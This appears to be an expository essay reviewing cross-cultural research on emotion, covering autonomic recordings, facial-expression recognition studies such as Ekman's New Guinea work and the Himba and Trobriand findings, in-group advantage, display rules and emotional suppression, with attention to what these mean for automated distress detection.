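If the gap is real, it has several possible explanations. The Minangkabau may not regard a racing heart as anger unless another person has provoked it, and nobody had. They may have felt the emotions but been reluctant to say so. Or posing a face may change the pulse partly through muscular effort. In that case the changes needn't reflect emotion in either group, and the Americans may have reported anger because they recognised the face they were making. A designer could treat the same reading as equally good evidence of anger in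 both groups only if the Minangkabau felt anger but didn't report it.

The similarity between the groups is also uncertain, because the study could have missed moderate differences in their patterns. With 46 and 62 people, an average difference between the groups has to be at least about 0.39 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and a true difference has to be at least about 0.55 standard deviations for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

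### Couples in the United States and later recordings

In 1997 Jeanne Tsai and Levenson compared Chinese American and European American dating couples during interpersonal conflict. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022), in *A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion*, report that the two groups had similar physiological reactions. This supports generalisation in a more natural setting than posed faces, because arguing partners have an event to appraise. But both groups lived in the United States, so the result is weak evidence about people who have grown up elsewhere.

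Matsumoto and Wilson's account of the 1990s cites only four papers on physiology across cultures, and Levenson is an author of all four. His findings would be more convincing if other laboratories had repeated them with larger groups. Textbooks sometimes make the evidence sound broader than it is. For a 1994 paper, Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott used questionnaires to ask people in many countries how their bodies had felt during past emotions, but did not measure their bodily responses. A Macmillan textbook cites this paper as support for the claim that surveys of different cultures have demonstrated distinct patterns of autonomic activity.

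More recently, Seah and Friedman recorded people's heart and facial muscle activity while they responded to emotional material. The 2025 editorial *Emotion dynamics* reports that the strength of the responses and how they unfolded over time could vary with culture, but it gives no sample size, so the finding is hard to weigh. Timing could matter a good deal in practice, because a program that measures the pulse for three seconds after a meme appears will miss people whose hearts respond in the fourth second.

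A much larger experiment, reported in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), used cameras instead of autonomic sensors. It analysed 45,231 facial reactions, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, to 2,185 videos. Many facial movements accompanied similar reported experiences in Japan and the other regions but differed in intensity. An engineer could correct that kind of difference by rescaling the measurements. But people can control their faces more easily than their pulses, and all three regions are wealthy and industrialised, so the result may not extend to skin conductance or to farmers in Sumatra.

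### Where people say they feel emotions

Volynets, Glerean and colleagues, in *Bodily Maps of Emotions Are Culturally Universal*, reached far more countries by asking people to describe their bodies instead of measuring them. Participants saw an emotion word between two body outlines. They coloured one outline where they felt activity increase during that emotion and the other where they felt it decrease. They did this for 13 emotions and a neutral state. The researchers combined each pair of drawings into one map of about 50,000 points.

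The final sample had 3,954 people aged 18 to 90 from 101 countries, but 82% were women and 78% lived in countries that the researchers classed as Western. The researchers advertised in English and showed everyone the emotion words in English.

Volynets and colleagues compared cultures by averaging the maps within each of the 15 countries that had at least 45 participants. For every emotion, the average maps were very similar across countries, with a mean correlation of at least 0.82. The emotion people were colouring explained much more of the variation in the maps than culture, sex or body size did.

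A correlation between averages can be high even when individuals have little in common. If any two people's maps correlate at r, whether or not they come from the same country, the averages of two groups of n people will correlate at:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If two people's maps correlate at only 0.1, the average maps of two groups of 45 people correlate at 4.5 / 5.4, or about 0.83. This is an illustration, and the individual maps in the study may have been much more alike. It shows that we can't tell from the agreement between countries whether one person's map would be a good guide to another's.

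The maps also differed in strength. Western participants reported more activation than others for several emotions, including fear, disgust and happiness. Older people reported weaker sensations than younger people, both for increased activity in emotions such as anger and fear and for decreased activity in sadness and depression. The link with age was small, with a correlation of about −0.11 between age and overall intensity, or roughly 1% of the variation. Older people's bodies may react less, or older people may notice their reactions less. They may also have gone over each area fewer times with the mouse, which made the colour less intense. The researchers studied people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people for decades, so the difference could also reflect when participants were born rather than how old they were.

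The bigger problem with using the maps as evidence about physiology is that a person can colour the chest for "love" without any change in heartbeat. English speakers talk about heavy hearts, cold feet and butterflies in the stomach, and people who learn the language often learn these phrases too. When someone reads "fear" on a screen, they may draw on memories of being afraid, but also on films, idioms and what they have learned about the body. Two people with the same idea of fear could produce similar maps even if their bodies react differently.

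Volynets and colleagues reply that, in their earlier research, maps drawn in response to words matched maps that people drew while experiments were making them feel emotions. They also argue that internal sensations should be less open to cultural learning than facial expressions, because other people can't easily see them. The match shows that the words capture what people report during an emotion, but a shared idea of fear could shape those reports too. The second argument doesn't account for how much people learn about sensations by talking about them. A child can learn that nervous people have butterflies without seeing anyone's stomach flutter. The researchers accept that their method "sacrifices the physiological specificity" of direct measurement.

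Researchers could combine the two methods by asking people in several countries to colour in maps while wearing sensors. They could then see whether those who reported a pounding heart actually had one, and whether this varied by country.

### Ranking, strength and meaning

The recordings give more support to a shared ranking than to the other two ways in which reactions might generalise. Heart rate was higher in anger than in disgust among both the Minangkabau and the Americans, and the pooled studies show the same order. But this is a ranking of emotions, and none of the comparisons tested whether two groups rank events alike.

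The evidence is weaker for the claim that people react with equal strength. The Americans' changes were larger than those of the Minangkabau, and the newer recordings also suggest that strength varies with culture. The main evidence for equal strength comes from Tsai and Levenson's couples.

The claim that a reading means the same thing in every group has the least support. Skin conductance responses rose about as much in happiness as in disgust, so even within one group it is hard to tell from a rise which emotion a person feels. If the report about the Minangkabau is accurate, the same bodily change accompanied an emotion in one society and often no reported emotion in the other. A program calibrated on the Americans would have recorded anger in men who said they were not angry, and no one could have determined from the recordings whether the program or the men were right.

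## Studies of facial expression across cultures

Researchers have compared faces across far more cultures than pulses, probably in part because photographs are easier to transport than blood-pressure cuffs. Most have shown people a picture of a face and asked what the person in it feels. Fewer have recorded the faces that people make when they are angry or afraid. Writers on "universal expressions" often merge the two kinds of study, although judging what a face expresses is different from making the expression.

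The most famous evidence on facial expression is about how people read faces, but a camera that scores distress depends on the faces people actually make when they are distressed. Even if everyone on earth read a scowl as anger, angry people might still seldom scowl.

### Pointing at photographs in New Guinea

The American psychologist Paul Ekman did much to establish the claim that facial expressions are universal. *Facial Expressions* (Ekman, 1999) summarizes results from 21 literate countries, where viewers chose one emotion word from a list of six to ten for each photograph of a posed face. A majority chose the expected word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21 countries, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18.

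People in all these countries could have learned the expressions from the same films and magazines. In 1967 Ekman therefore went to Papua New Guinea to work with the South Fore, who still used stone tools and, by his account, had never seen a photograph or a film. *Constants across cultures in the face and emotion* (Ekman and Friesen, 1971) reports an experiment in which a translator read a short story aloud and the listener pointed to the matching face. Adults chose among three photographs and children between two. In the sadness story, someone's child had died. In the fear story, a wild pig stood in the doorway of a house while the person inside had no weapon and the rest of the village was away.

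According to the tables in *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, adults picked the expected face 86% to 100% of the time for happiness, 82% to 87% for anger and 69% to 87% for sadness. The results for fear depended heavily on which other faces lay beside the fearful one:

| Other two faces | Adults tested | Chose the fearful face |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness and disgust | 31 | 87% |
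| Anger and happiness | 35 | 86% |
| Disgust and happiness | 26 | 85% |
| Anger and disgust | 92 | 64% |
| Surprise and disgust | 31 | 52% |
| Surprise and happiness | 65 | 48% |
| Surprise and sadness | 57 | 28% |

Adults trying to pick the fearful face from three photographs did no better than the 33% expected from guessing when the other faces showed surprise and sadness. But 64% picked it when the other faces showed anger and disgust. All three of those expressions are unpleasant, so people needed more than a sense of whether a face looked pleasant or unpleasant to pick out the fearful one.

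### How a short list raises agreement

A viewer who doesn't recognise an expression can still choose the expected answer by luck, and the chance of this rises as the list gets shorter. If a share k of viewers recognise the expression and everyone else guesses among m remaining options, then:

agreement = k + (1 − k) / m

If 40% of viewers recognised the expression in a photograph, about 40% would give the expected word when asked to supply their own. If they chose from a list of six words instead, and those who didn't recognise the expression guessed at random, agreement would be 50% (0.4 + 0.6/6).

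Most viewers can also rule out some of the words they are offered. In *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues consider a viewer who notices only that a face is unpleasant and highly activated. This leaves three of the words happy, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted and sad. If only 40% of viewers recognise the expression and the rest guess among those three words, agreement on the photograph would be 60%. If the rest could narrow the choice to two words, it would be 70%.

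People can also use elimination across a whole set of pictures. If someone matching six faces to six words can use each word only once and knows five of the faces, they get the sixth right automatically. The textbook that reproduces the New Guinea tables mentions that students who do an exercise like this in class often identify disgust first and contempt last, which suggests that they assign contempt to whichever face is left.

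Guessing alone does not explain the New Guinea results. When the alternatives to the angry face were sadness and surprise, 82% of adults chose correctly. If those who didn't know the answer guessed among all three photographs, the formula gives k, the share who knew it, as 73%. If they could always rule out one photograph, k is still 64%. However, the stories contained clues. The anger story could include the words "about to fight", and one of the disgust stories described a person looking at something that smells bad. A listener could match a wrinkled nose to a bad smell without having any idea of disgust as an emotion.

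An earlier test of the Fore, published in 1969, used emotion words instead of stories. Only 50% of those tested in the Fore language chose anger for the angry face, compared with at least 82% in the later experiment. Ekman and his colleagues changed both the prompt and the number of options between the two tests, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the gap.

Ekman replies that if the words on the list had nothing to do with the faces, people would have disagreed with one another, and they did not. This is a good answer to the claim that the method creates agreement out of nothing, but a weaker one to the possibility that people share only a coarse reading, such as "unpleasant and agitated", and choose "fear" because it is the closest word on a short list.

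He also cites experiments in which viewers supplied their own words. In one, by the psychologist James Russell, a prominent critic of universality, Canadians, Greeks and Japanese people described photographs of six emotions. The most frequent word was the expected one in 17 of 18 cases. In the other, the Japanese most often called the fearful face surprised. However, the most frequent word was not necessarily chosen by a majority, and all three groups lived in literate, industrialised societies.

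Ekman has a better reply to another worry, that his team unwittingly steered the Fore. The anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who thought he was wrong, repeated the experiment with the Dani of western New Guinea and got nearly identical results. Their expectations can't have produced those results, but they used the same method, so any help that the stories and short lists gave the Fore was also available to the Dani.

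### Sorting faces without words

In the 2010s, new research teams visited remote communities and used different tasks from those in earlier studies. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* links the renewed doubts to the narrow range of cultures in the early research, the assumption that Western laboratory methods would work anywhere, and failed replications in psychology more broadly.

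*Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia. The final sample had 54 Himba, and the researchers recruited 68 visitors to a Boston science museum for comparison. Each person received 36 photographs of six African Americans posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Participants sorted the photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion, using as many piles as they needed. Half the participants sorted freely, while the other half heard a list of six emotion words before they started and at intervals as they worked.

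Without hearing the words, the Americans separated the smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but mixed the pouting faces with the nose-wrinkling ones. The Himba separated the smiling, wide-eyed and neutral faces more or less cleanly and mixed the rest. After hearing the words, the Americans formed all six expected groups, while the Himba formed clear groups only for the smiling and wide-eyed faces.

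The Himba also described their piles differently. On average, they used 0.8 emotion words, such as "sadness", for their whole set of piles, compared with 4.5 for the Americans. They more often named an action, such as laughing or looking. They may have been less inclined to guess at feelings from a photograph, so a pile labelled "looking" doesn't mean that its maker misread fear.

Gendron and colleagues calculated what share of each pile showed a single intended expression. The average was 49.6% for the Himba and 67.1% for the Americans. Across both groups, the average rose only from 54.2% to 58.6% when participants heard emotion words, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067). The experiment is therefore good evidence that the Himba and the Americans sorted differently, but weaker evidence that emotion words caused the familiar pattern.

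Sorting three dozen photographs is an unfamiliar task for people who rarely handle them. Gendron and colleagues had to repeat the instructions to some Himba participants (fewer than a quarter) who first grouped the pictures by person. The team responds that the Himba have done well on other demanding tests and that, as a group, they sorted the photographs in a consistent way. These points reduce the concern about the task but don't remove it. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two further studies in northern Tanzania, which also found little evidence of universal emotion perception. The Hadza are particularly relevant because, according to the evolutionary argument, these expressions arose among hunter-gatherers.

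### The gasping face

In the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, the two researchers who collected the data had learned the local language and needed no translator, which removed one possible source of error. In *Reading Emotions From Faces*, Crivelli and colleagues showed children and adolescents six photographs of faces and asked who felt happy, sad, angry, afraid or disgusted. The 113 Spanish children chose the expected face on 83% to 100% of trials. The 68 Trobrianders did so on 58% of trials for happiness and 7% to 46% for the other emotions. On Matemo Island in Mozambique, 36 young people matched smiles to happiness on 56% of trials and the other faces to the expected emotions on 22% to 53%. Chance was about 17%, so the Trobriand and Matemo participants matched several of the faces more often than chance, but much less often than the Spanish children did.

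In a second paper from the project, *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked 36 Trobrianders to match faces to emotions, and another 36 to match them to intentions such as threatening or submitting. Western viewers usually call a face with wide eyes and an open mouth fearful. Unexpectedly, 56% of the first group chose it as the angry person, and 69% of the second group chose it as the person making a threat. Only 6% of each group chose the scowl.

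The team then told 58 other Trobriand adolescents and 58 Spanish adolescents a story about an aggressor and asked which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% chose the scowl. The scowl was the most common choice among the Spaniards, but only 47% chose it.

Trobrianders saw the gasping face as a threat, but it was also the face they chose most often for fear, at 39%. The team attributes this to the broad meanings of the local emotion words. The older New Guinea data contain a hint of the same ambiguity. In the 1969 test, between a quarter and a third of the Fore called the fearful face angry, but almost no one noticed because fear was still the most common answer.

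Suttie (2017) collected replies from two psychologists, Jessica Tracy and Disa Sauter. Tracy pointed to the many studies since Ekman's first that found similar results, and to her own finding that people blind from birth can produce a display of pride they have never seen. Sauter questioned whether the Trobriand findings were consistent with one another. Her doubt is reasonable, because 58% of Trobriand choices matched the smile to happiness in one paper and 100% did in the other, although the same team used a very similar task. The result for the gasp is better supported, because it appeared with emotion words, with intentions and with the attack story, on several islands and with two different people posing. But the photographs were of white Westerners, and all the participants were young.

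### Do people make these faces when they feel the emotion?

Ekman also asked some of the Fore to show how they would look if they were the person in a story. Americans who watched videotapes of these poses could identify the emotions, except that they confused fear with surprise. This doesn't show that the Fore made the same faces when a child actually died or a pig actually appeared in the doorway, because people who pose an emotion may exaggerate it or draw on a convention. Ekman did film some spontaneous reactions, including that of a Fore woman who made the expected face when he angered her by looking straight at her in public. But he describes these as informal observations and gives no counts.

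The most recent survey of such evidence, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026), favours universality. It reviewed 21 studies of the faces that people from different cultures make. Spontaneous expressions were largely similar across cultures and varied mainly in intensity and frequency. Posed expressions varied more. For instance, Japanese adults who acted out a disgusting scenario did not make the textbook disgust face, with its wrinkled nose. If posing exaggerates cultural differences, some of the disagreement in earlier research may come from the posed photographs it used rather than the people who viewed them.

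This pattern fits the model favoured by Matsumoto and Wilson, who defend universality. On that model, immediate reactions such as spontaneous expressions should be similar everywhere, while self-reports, values and beliefs about emotion should vary with culture. The studies of spontaneous expression support this only for a narrow range of cultures. Most compared Americans or Western Europeans with Japanese or Chinese people, and none recorded a remote group like the Himba.

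Similarity between cultures also doesn't mean that a facial expression identifies an emotion. If angry people in every culture scowled a quarter of the time, the cultures would match, but a camera that relied on scowls would miss three-quarters of the anger in each. The review includes experiments in which researchers gently held down the arms of 11-month-old American, Japanese and Chinese babies to provoke anger, and showed them a growling toy gorilla to provoke fear. The babies' expressions were largely similar across the three cultures, but neither emotion was clearly linked to a particular expression. In Ekman's film experiment with Japanese and American students, about 20% of the viewers in each country showed no facial activity.

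Barrett and colleagues found in their 2019 review that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but that they often express anger in other ways and also scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating. A scowl therefore does poorly on two of the review's conditions, reliability and specificity. Defenders of universality can accept much of this, since Ekman writes that people can feel an emotion without showing it and can show one they don't feel. He claims that particular facial expressions are connected to particular emotions. When expressions are used to measure emotion, the strength of that connection matters at least as much as whether it exists.

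### In-group advantage

People tend to judge emotions more accurately when the person expressing them comes from their own culture, which psychologists call the in-group advantage. Measuring it properly requires two groups, each judging faces from both. Suppose group A scores 80% on its own faces and 70% on B's, while group B scores 75% on its own and 65% on A's. The average is 77.5% within groups and 67.5% between them, so the advantage is 10 percentage points. Testing only group A would not be enough, because B's faces might be harder for everyone to read.

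In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled the cross-cultural research on recognising emotion, most of it on faces. They found that people recognised emotions from other cultures at rates better than chance but did better with their own, and that this advantage was smaller between groups with more contact. Gendron and colleagues point out that so many of the studies had given participants a list of emotion words that the analysis could not compare them with studies that had not.

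People recognize emotion in voices in much the same pattern. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2020) combines 37 studies, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners identified emotions in foreign voices better than chance, and did better still with voices from their own culture. Their accuracy fell as the cultural distance between speaker and listener grew.

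One explanation is that expressions have dialects. Members of a group who interact mostly with each other develop small habits of expression that outsiders find harder to read. *Vocal communication across cultures* adds that these differences must have a limit, since frowns will probably never come to function as smiles. The review by Gallant and colleagues includes direct evidence of such habits. Students from Quebec and Gabon who posed the same emotions used somewhat different facial muscles, especially for emotions that arise mainly between people, such as anger, contempt and shame. An insult or a sexist meme is likely to provoke these same emotions.

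A better-than-chance result can be ambiguous. In an experiment with voices, Gendron et al. (2015) found that the Himba could tell pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones but not, for example, anger from fear. Sauter, Ekman and two colleagues, who had earlier reported that the Himba recognise specific emotions in voices, reanalysed their own data and concluded that telling pleasant from unpleasant could not explain their result. The two teams have not resolved this disagreement.

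### Millions of videos and the labels behind them

Software that tracks facial movement has allowed much larger comparisons. One of the studies in the 2026 review analysed the faces of 740,984 adults in 12 countries as they watched commercials. People in individualist countries furrowed their brows more. A system that treated a furrowed brow as distress would score those viewers as more distressed. The study measured movement rather than feeling, so it can't show whether they were.

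Other researchers collected images from the internet. An analysis of 7.2 million images and videos, from countries including China, Iran and Mexico, identified eight expressions specific to particular cultures. Another study of online images found 17 blends, such as happy surprise, that people produced consistently across cultures. The images in that study came from searches for emotion words, which favour faces that match someone's idea of the emotion. A search for "angry" is unlikely to return a picture of a furious man with a blank face.

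The best-known work of this kind is by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues. In 2021 they used a neural network to score 16 kinds of expression, including awe, pain and triumph, in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Other software identified what was happening in each video, such as a firework display or a sports match. Each expression tended to occur in particular situations, and about 70% of this pattern was shared across 12 regions of the world.

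The network had learned its 16 categories from English-speaking raters, and critics have asked whether the result merely reflects those raters' ideas. The labels can't have created the regularity by themselves, because the pattern labelled "awe" would still appear at fireworks in many countries if we renamed it "pattern 7". But the labels do affect which feeling we infer from a pattern. The raters supplied the word "awe", and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The labels also limit what the network can find, because it was trained on distinctions that its raters could make. If they had never seen a gasp used as a threat, the network would not have learned to recognise one.

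Cowen and Keltner's 2024 experiment with viewers in North America, Europe and Japan avoids part of this problem because participants reported their own feelings. It is better evidence for a designer than the 6 million videos, even though it covers far fewer countries. In an earlier study, Daniel Cordaro, Keltner and colleagues asked 108 students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States to pose 22 emotions. The poses shared core movements but also included 104 local variations, such as lowering the head in China and puckering the lips with an open mouth in India.

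### Scoring distress from faces

People across cultures recognize the smile more consistently than any other expression, but it is the least useful one for detecting distress. Every task with the usual six emotions includes only one clearly pleasant face, so people can identify it just by telling pleasant from unpleasant. A distress score has to rely on fear, anger, sadness and disgust, and the Himba, the Trobrianders and the islanders of Matemo were much less likely to match or sort those expressions as Western researchers expected. The absence of a smile doesn't indicate distress either, since most people don't smile while reading.

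Designers usually train such a system by showing faces to annotators and asking how distressed each person looks. Like the sexism detector, the system learns to reproduce its annotators' judgements, which makes the annotators part of the standard. If they all come from one culture, the in-group advantage makes them less accurate about everyone else. Testing the system against more annotators from the same culture would not reveal the error, because they would make the same mistakes. For example, a system trained on Spanish annotators' judgements could watch aVideo of a quarrel in the Trobriand Islands and rate the man making a threat as frightened, and a new panel of Spanish annotators would probably agree.

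To find such errors, researchers would need evidence from the people in the pictures, such as their own reports or knowledge of what had just happened to them, collected separately in each group where the system will operate. Until they have it, a system can report facial movements instead of emotions. The Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978, describes a face by numbered muscle movements and does not require the coder to name an emotion. If software records a lowered brow for two seconds, people in any country can check that against the video. To call the same two seconds "distress", they would need to know things about the person and the situation that the video may not show.

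## Display rules and what they do to a measured reaction

People often hide distress because of who they are with. In 1969 Ekman and Wallace Friesen called the norms people follow in doing this "display rules". According to Ekman (1993), they wanted to explain how cultural differences could conceal universal expressions. Children know and follow such rules by age six, according to Matsumoto and Wilson.

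On Ekman's theory, an emotion triggers an inborn expression, and a learned rule can alter it before it reaches the face. Suppose a woman is moderately angry at a sexist joke told over a work dinner. She could alter her display in five ways:

| Alteration | What she does | How a camera might score her |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify | Scowls harder than she feels, so that the joker notices | Very upset |
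| Reduce | Frowns slightly | Barely upset |
| Neutralise | Keeps a blank face | Not upset |
| Mask | Laughs along | Amused |
| Qualify | Frowns, then smiles to signal that she won't make a fuss | Unclear |

Display rules depend on who is present, in ways that can differ between cultures. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural display rules* describes a 1990 study in which Americans found showing negative emotions more acceptable with people close to them, while Japanese participants found it more acceptable with outsiders. A designer therefore can't correct a camera's readings just by assuming that people in one country show less emotion than people in another.

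### Japanese and American students watch surgery films

Friesen tested the idea in his 1972 doctoral dissertation, *Cultural differences in facial expressions in a social situation*. Male students in Tokyo and California watched a neutral travelogue and stressful films, including scenes of surgery and accidents, while a hidden camera recorded their faces. Ekman and Friesen chose Japan because of the popular belief that Japanese people are inscrutable. They hoped to show that this impression came from people masking negative feelings in front of authority figures.

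The students first watched alone. In one analysis, observers in both countries saw the recordings and guessed whether each student had been watching a stressful film. Their guesses agreed closely, whichever country the student came from. But as Ekman recognised, the guesses would also have agreed if every Japanese student had looked disgusted and every American had looked sad.

Matsumoto, in *Culture and Emotional Expression*, reports that coders who didn't know which film was playing scored each student's facial movements during three minutes of the neutral films and three minutes of the last stressful clip. Disgust, sadness, anger and surprise were the most common expressions. The correlation between the two countries was 0.88 for how often students showed each emotion with the whole face. For separate areas of the face, it ranged from 0.72 around the eyes to 0.92 for the brows.

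These are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the frequencies. If the Japanese students had made every expression half as often as the Americans, the correlation would still have been 1. The figures are good evidence that the same expressions were common in both groups, but they don't show that the students reacted with equal strength.

When an experimenter in a white coat later joined each student, the Japanese students showed more positive and fewer negative expressions than the Americans. Ekman concluded that they were masking their distress with smiles, and many textbooks repeat this as the standard demonstration of display rules.

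### What Fridlund disputes

Alan Fridlund, a psychologist who once wrote papers with Ekman, thinks the experiment shows much less. In *Inside-Out*, he and Carlos Crivelli, one of the researchers behind the Trobriand studies, point out that the usual account leaves out a condition. By their account, students watched the films alone, then with the experimenter present, and finally answered his questions while the films played again, and the two nationalities differed only in this last condition. If that is right, an authority figure's presence was not enough to change the students' faces.

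Ekman agrees that there were three conditions and that only the last produced a difference, but he describes them differently. In his version, the experimenter interviewed the students first and then sat with them during the films. He explains that the interview provoked too little negative emotion for anyone to need to mask it. This is a reasonable reply if his description is correct. It fails on Crivelli and Fridlund's description, in which an unpleasant film was playing in the middle condition as well. (They write that Ekman acknowledged this condition in 2017, but his 1999 chapter already discusses it.)

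Fridlund also objects that the masking explanation assumes both groups felt the same thing. Japanese students may have felt differently from Americans about the white-coated experimenter, which could explain the difference in their faces without a display rule. Ekman's team asked the students how they had felt but never analysed the answers, because a rule against showing distress to an authority figure would also discourage students from reporting it to him. Ekman relies on earlier research by Richard Lazarus and colleagues, who had found the same physiological response to the films in both countries.

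That evidence is inconclusive, because two groups can have similar bodily responses but different emotions. Lazarus's findings also came from earlier viewers, so they don't show how Friesen's students felt about the experimenter.

In 1997 Ekman accepted that people may follow some display rules even when alone, perhaps because they imagine how others would react. This is plausible, since someone who has spent years learning not to cry in public may also hold back tears in an empty room. But Fridlund (2015) observes in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* that this undermines the experiment's baseline. Display rules may also have altered the faces the students made alone.

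Fridlund sees facial displays as tools for influencing other people. A scowl is a way to warn someone off, and a sad face is a way to ask for help. On this view, the Japanese students' smiles were messages to the experimenter and did not hide a truer expression. Both theories predict that a person's expression will vary with who is watching as well as with what upset them, so camera-based measures have the same problem whichever theory is right.

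### Rules across 32 countries and within one

In 2008 David Matsumoto, Seung Hee Yoo, Johnny Fontaine and colleagues published a survey of display rules covering more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. Respondents said what they should do if they felt various emotions towards family, friends, colleagues or strangers. The options were to show the feeling as it was or to alter its expression in ways like those in the table above.

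People in all the countries approved of showing more emotion to members of their own group than to outsiders. Respondents in individualist countries, where people give more weight to personal wishes than to the needs of the group, approved of more expression overall, especially of positive emotions. But the country averages were fairly close together, near the middle of the scale.

A small gap between averages leaves plenty of room for compatriots to differ. The share of the variation that lies between countries is:

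share between countries = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

In an invented example, expressiveness scores run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between country averages and 0.12 between people in the same country. The variances are 0.0016 and 0.0144, so only 10% of the variation lies between countries. If two countries' averages differ by 0.08 and scores within each follow a bell curve, a random person from the less expressive country will still score higher than a random person from the other about 32% of the time. Correcting everyone's readings by nationality would make many individual scores less accurate.

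Crivelli and Fridlund complain that questionnaires like this have changed the meaning of "display rule". The term originally referred to something that alters an expression before it appears on the face, whereas respondents report what they think people ought to show. Their point is fair, and it limits what a designer can do with the survey, because a man may believe he should hide his anger from his boss and still fail to do so.

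Matsumoto and Kupperbusch (2001), in *Idiocentric and allocentric differences in emotional expression*, measured facial expressions within a single national group. They recruited European American women and used a questionnaire to separate those with more individualist attitudes from those with more collectivist ones. The women watched pleasant clips, including a puppy playing with a flower, and unpleasant ones, including an amputation. The researchers attached dummy electrodes to draw attention away from the women's faces, which a hidden camera was filming. Everyone first watched alone. For the second viewing, half the women watched alone again, and half watched with "the professor in charge of the research" sitting beside the television.

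Afterwards, 183 students rated the emotions they saw in short recordings of 40 women, on a scale from 1 to 9. These are the average ratings of anger during the amputation:

| Women's attitudes | Second viewing | Anger in first viewing | Anger in second viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More collectivist | With the professor | 2.50 | 1.92 |
| More collectivist | Alone | 2.55 | 3.29 |
| More individualist | With the professor | 2.39 | 2.75 |
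| More individualist | Alone | 3.05 | 3.07 |

With the professor present, the collectivist women also smiled more and showed less of every other negative emotion. But the feelings the women reported did not differ in the same way between groups or conditions. Ekman had inferred this pattern for the Japanese students, and here it appeared among women who shared a nationality and ethnicity.

The experiment improves on Friesen's because it included women who watched alone twice, and because the researchers analysed reported feelings. But each row of the table covers only ten women, and the main statistical test treated the 183 raters as its sample. The test is therefore good evidence that other raters would see the same difference in these women, but much weaker evidence that other women would behave the same way.

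Some occasions lead nearly everyone to change the emotion they display, whatever their country. Matsumoto and a colleague studied photographs of judo medal matches at the 2004 Olympics, with competitors from 35 countries. None of the silver medallists smiled when they lost the final. At the medal ceremony, usually about half an hour after the day's last match, 54 of the 56 athletes smiled as they received their medals. The researchers found no significant cultural differences at either moment. Some silver medallists may have cheered up by then, but photographs of the ceremony alone would not have shown how badly they had taken the defeat.

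Matsumoto thinks their smiles revealed the masking, because the winners more often contracted the muscles around their eyes, producing what psychologists call a Duchenne smile. Software could use that sign to detect masking if it were reliable, but Crivelli and Fridlund cite later research showing that people can fake Duchenne smiles and make them during intense but unpleasant experiences.

Display rules also influence the people who label faces to train such software. In an experiment reported in *Culture, Display Rules, and Emotion Judgments* (Matsumoto, Choi and colleagues, 2018), these rules accounted for 69% of the variance in the differences between American and Japanese ratings of other people's expressions.

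### Wanting to feel calm

While display rules concern what people show, the psychologist Jeanne Tsai studies what people want to feel, which she calls ideal affect. As Matsumoto and Wilson recount, she and her colleagues found that European Americans and Asian Americans valued excitement and similar states more than Hong Kong Chinese did, and that Hong Kong Chinese valued calm more.

Someone who keeps a still face after an insult may be furious but following a display rule. Or they may value calm and have tried to let the insult go. If that worked, a low reading on a skin sensor would be accurate.

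However, wanting to be calm does not make a person calm. In Tsai's research, cultural values were better at predicting the feelings people wanted than the feelings they had. Temperament and personality predicted actual feelings better than cultural values did. A culture's ideals are therefore a poor guide to whether a quiet member of that culture is distressed.

### What hiding a feeling does to the body

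Recording signals such as sweat instead of filming faces only partly avoids the effect of display rules. Few people can keep their palms from sweating, but hiding a feeling can itself change the body, so the measurements can still be affected.

In 1993, James Gross and Robert Levenson showed 85 men and women a short, disgusting film. Some simply watched, while others tried not to let any feelings show. The second group showed less on their faces but reported just as much disgust. Their hearts beat more slowly and they moved less, but they blinked more, and skin conductance and other measures indicated greater sympathetic nervous activity. Heart rate alone would therefore have suggested that the people hiding their disgust were calmer than the others, while skin conductance alone would have suggested that they were more upset.

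In 1997 Gross and Levenson ran a similar experiment with 180 women, who saw sad, neutral and amusing films. Suppression increased sympathetic activity in the heart and blood vessels during the sad and amusing films, but had no detectable bodily effect during the neutral one. This suggests that the increase comes from holding back an emotion rather than from keeping the face still. Suppression also reduced how much amusement the women reported. A viewer who tries not to laugh at a meme may therefore find it less funny but show more bodily arousal, which researchers measuring harm could mistake for distress.

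These participants suppressed their expressions because a researcher asked them to. People who have suppressed theirs since childhood may find it easier, and several studies suggest that the effects of suppression vary with culture.

In 2009 Emily Butler, Tiane Lee and Gross measured blood pressure in women who talked in pairs about a distressing film. Among European Americans, women who expressed more emotion had lower blood pressure. Among Asian Americans, the relationship tended to be the reverse. If both patterns hold, hidden distress would accompany a higher reading in the first group and a lower one in the second. But the study was correlational, so it can't show that expressing emotion caused the difference. Calmer conversations may have made it easier for some women to express emotion.

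In a 2011 study, José Soto and colleagues asked 71 European American students and 100 Hong Kong Chinese students how often they hid their emotions. Students who hid them more often had lower wellbeing in the American group but not in the Chinese group. These results fit the idea that hiding emotions is less burdensome where people expect it, but the study used only questionnaires, so it provides no direct evidence about bodily reactions.

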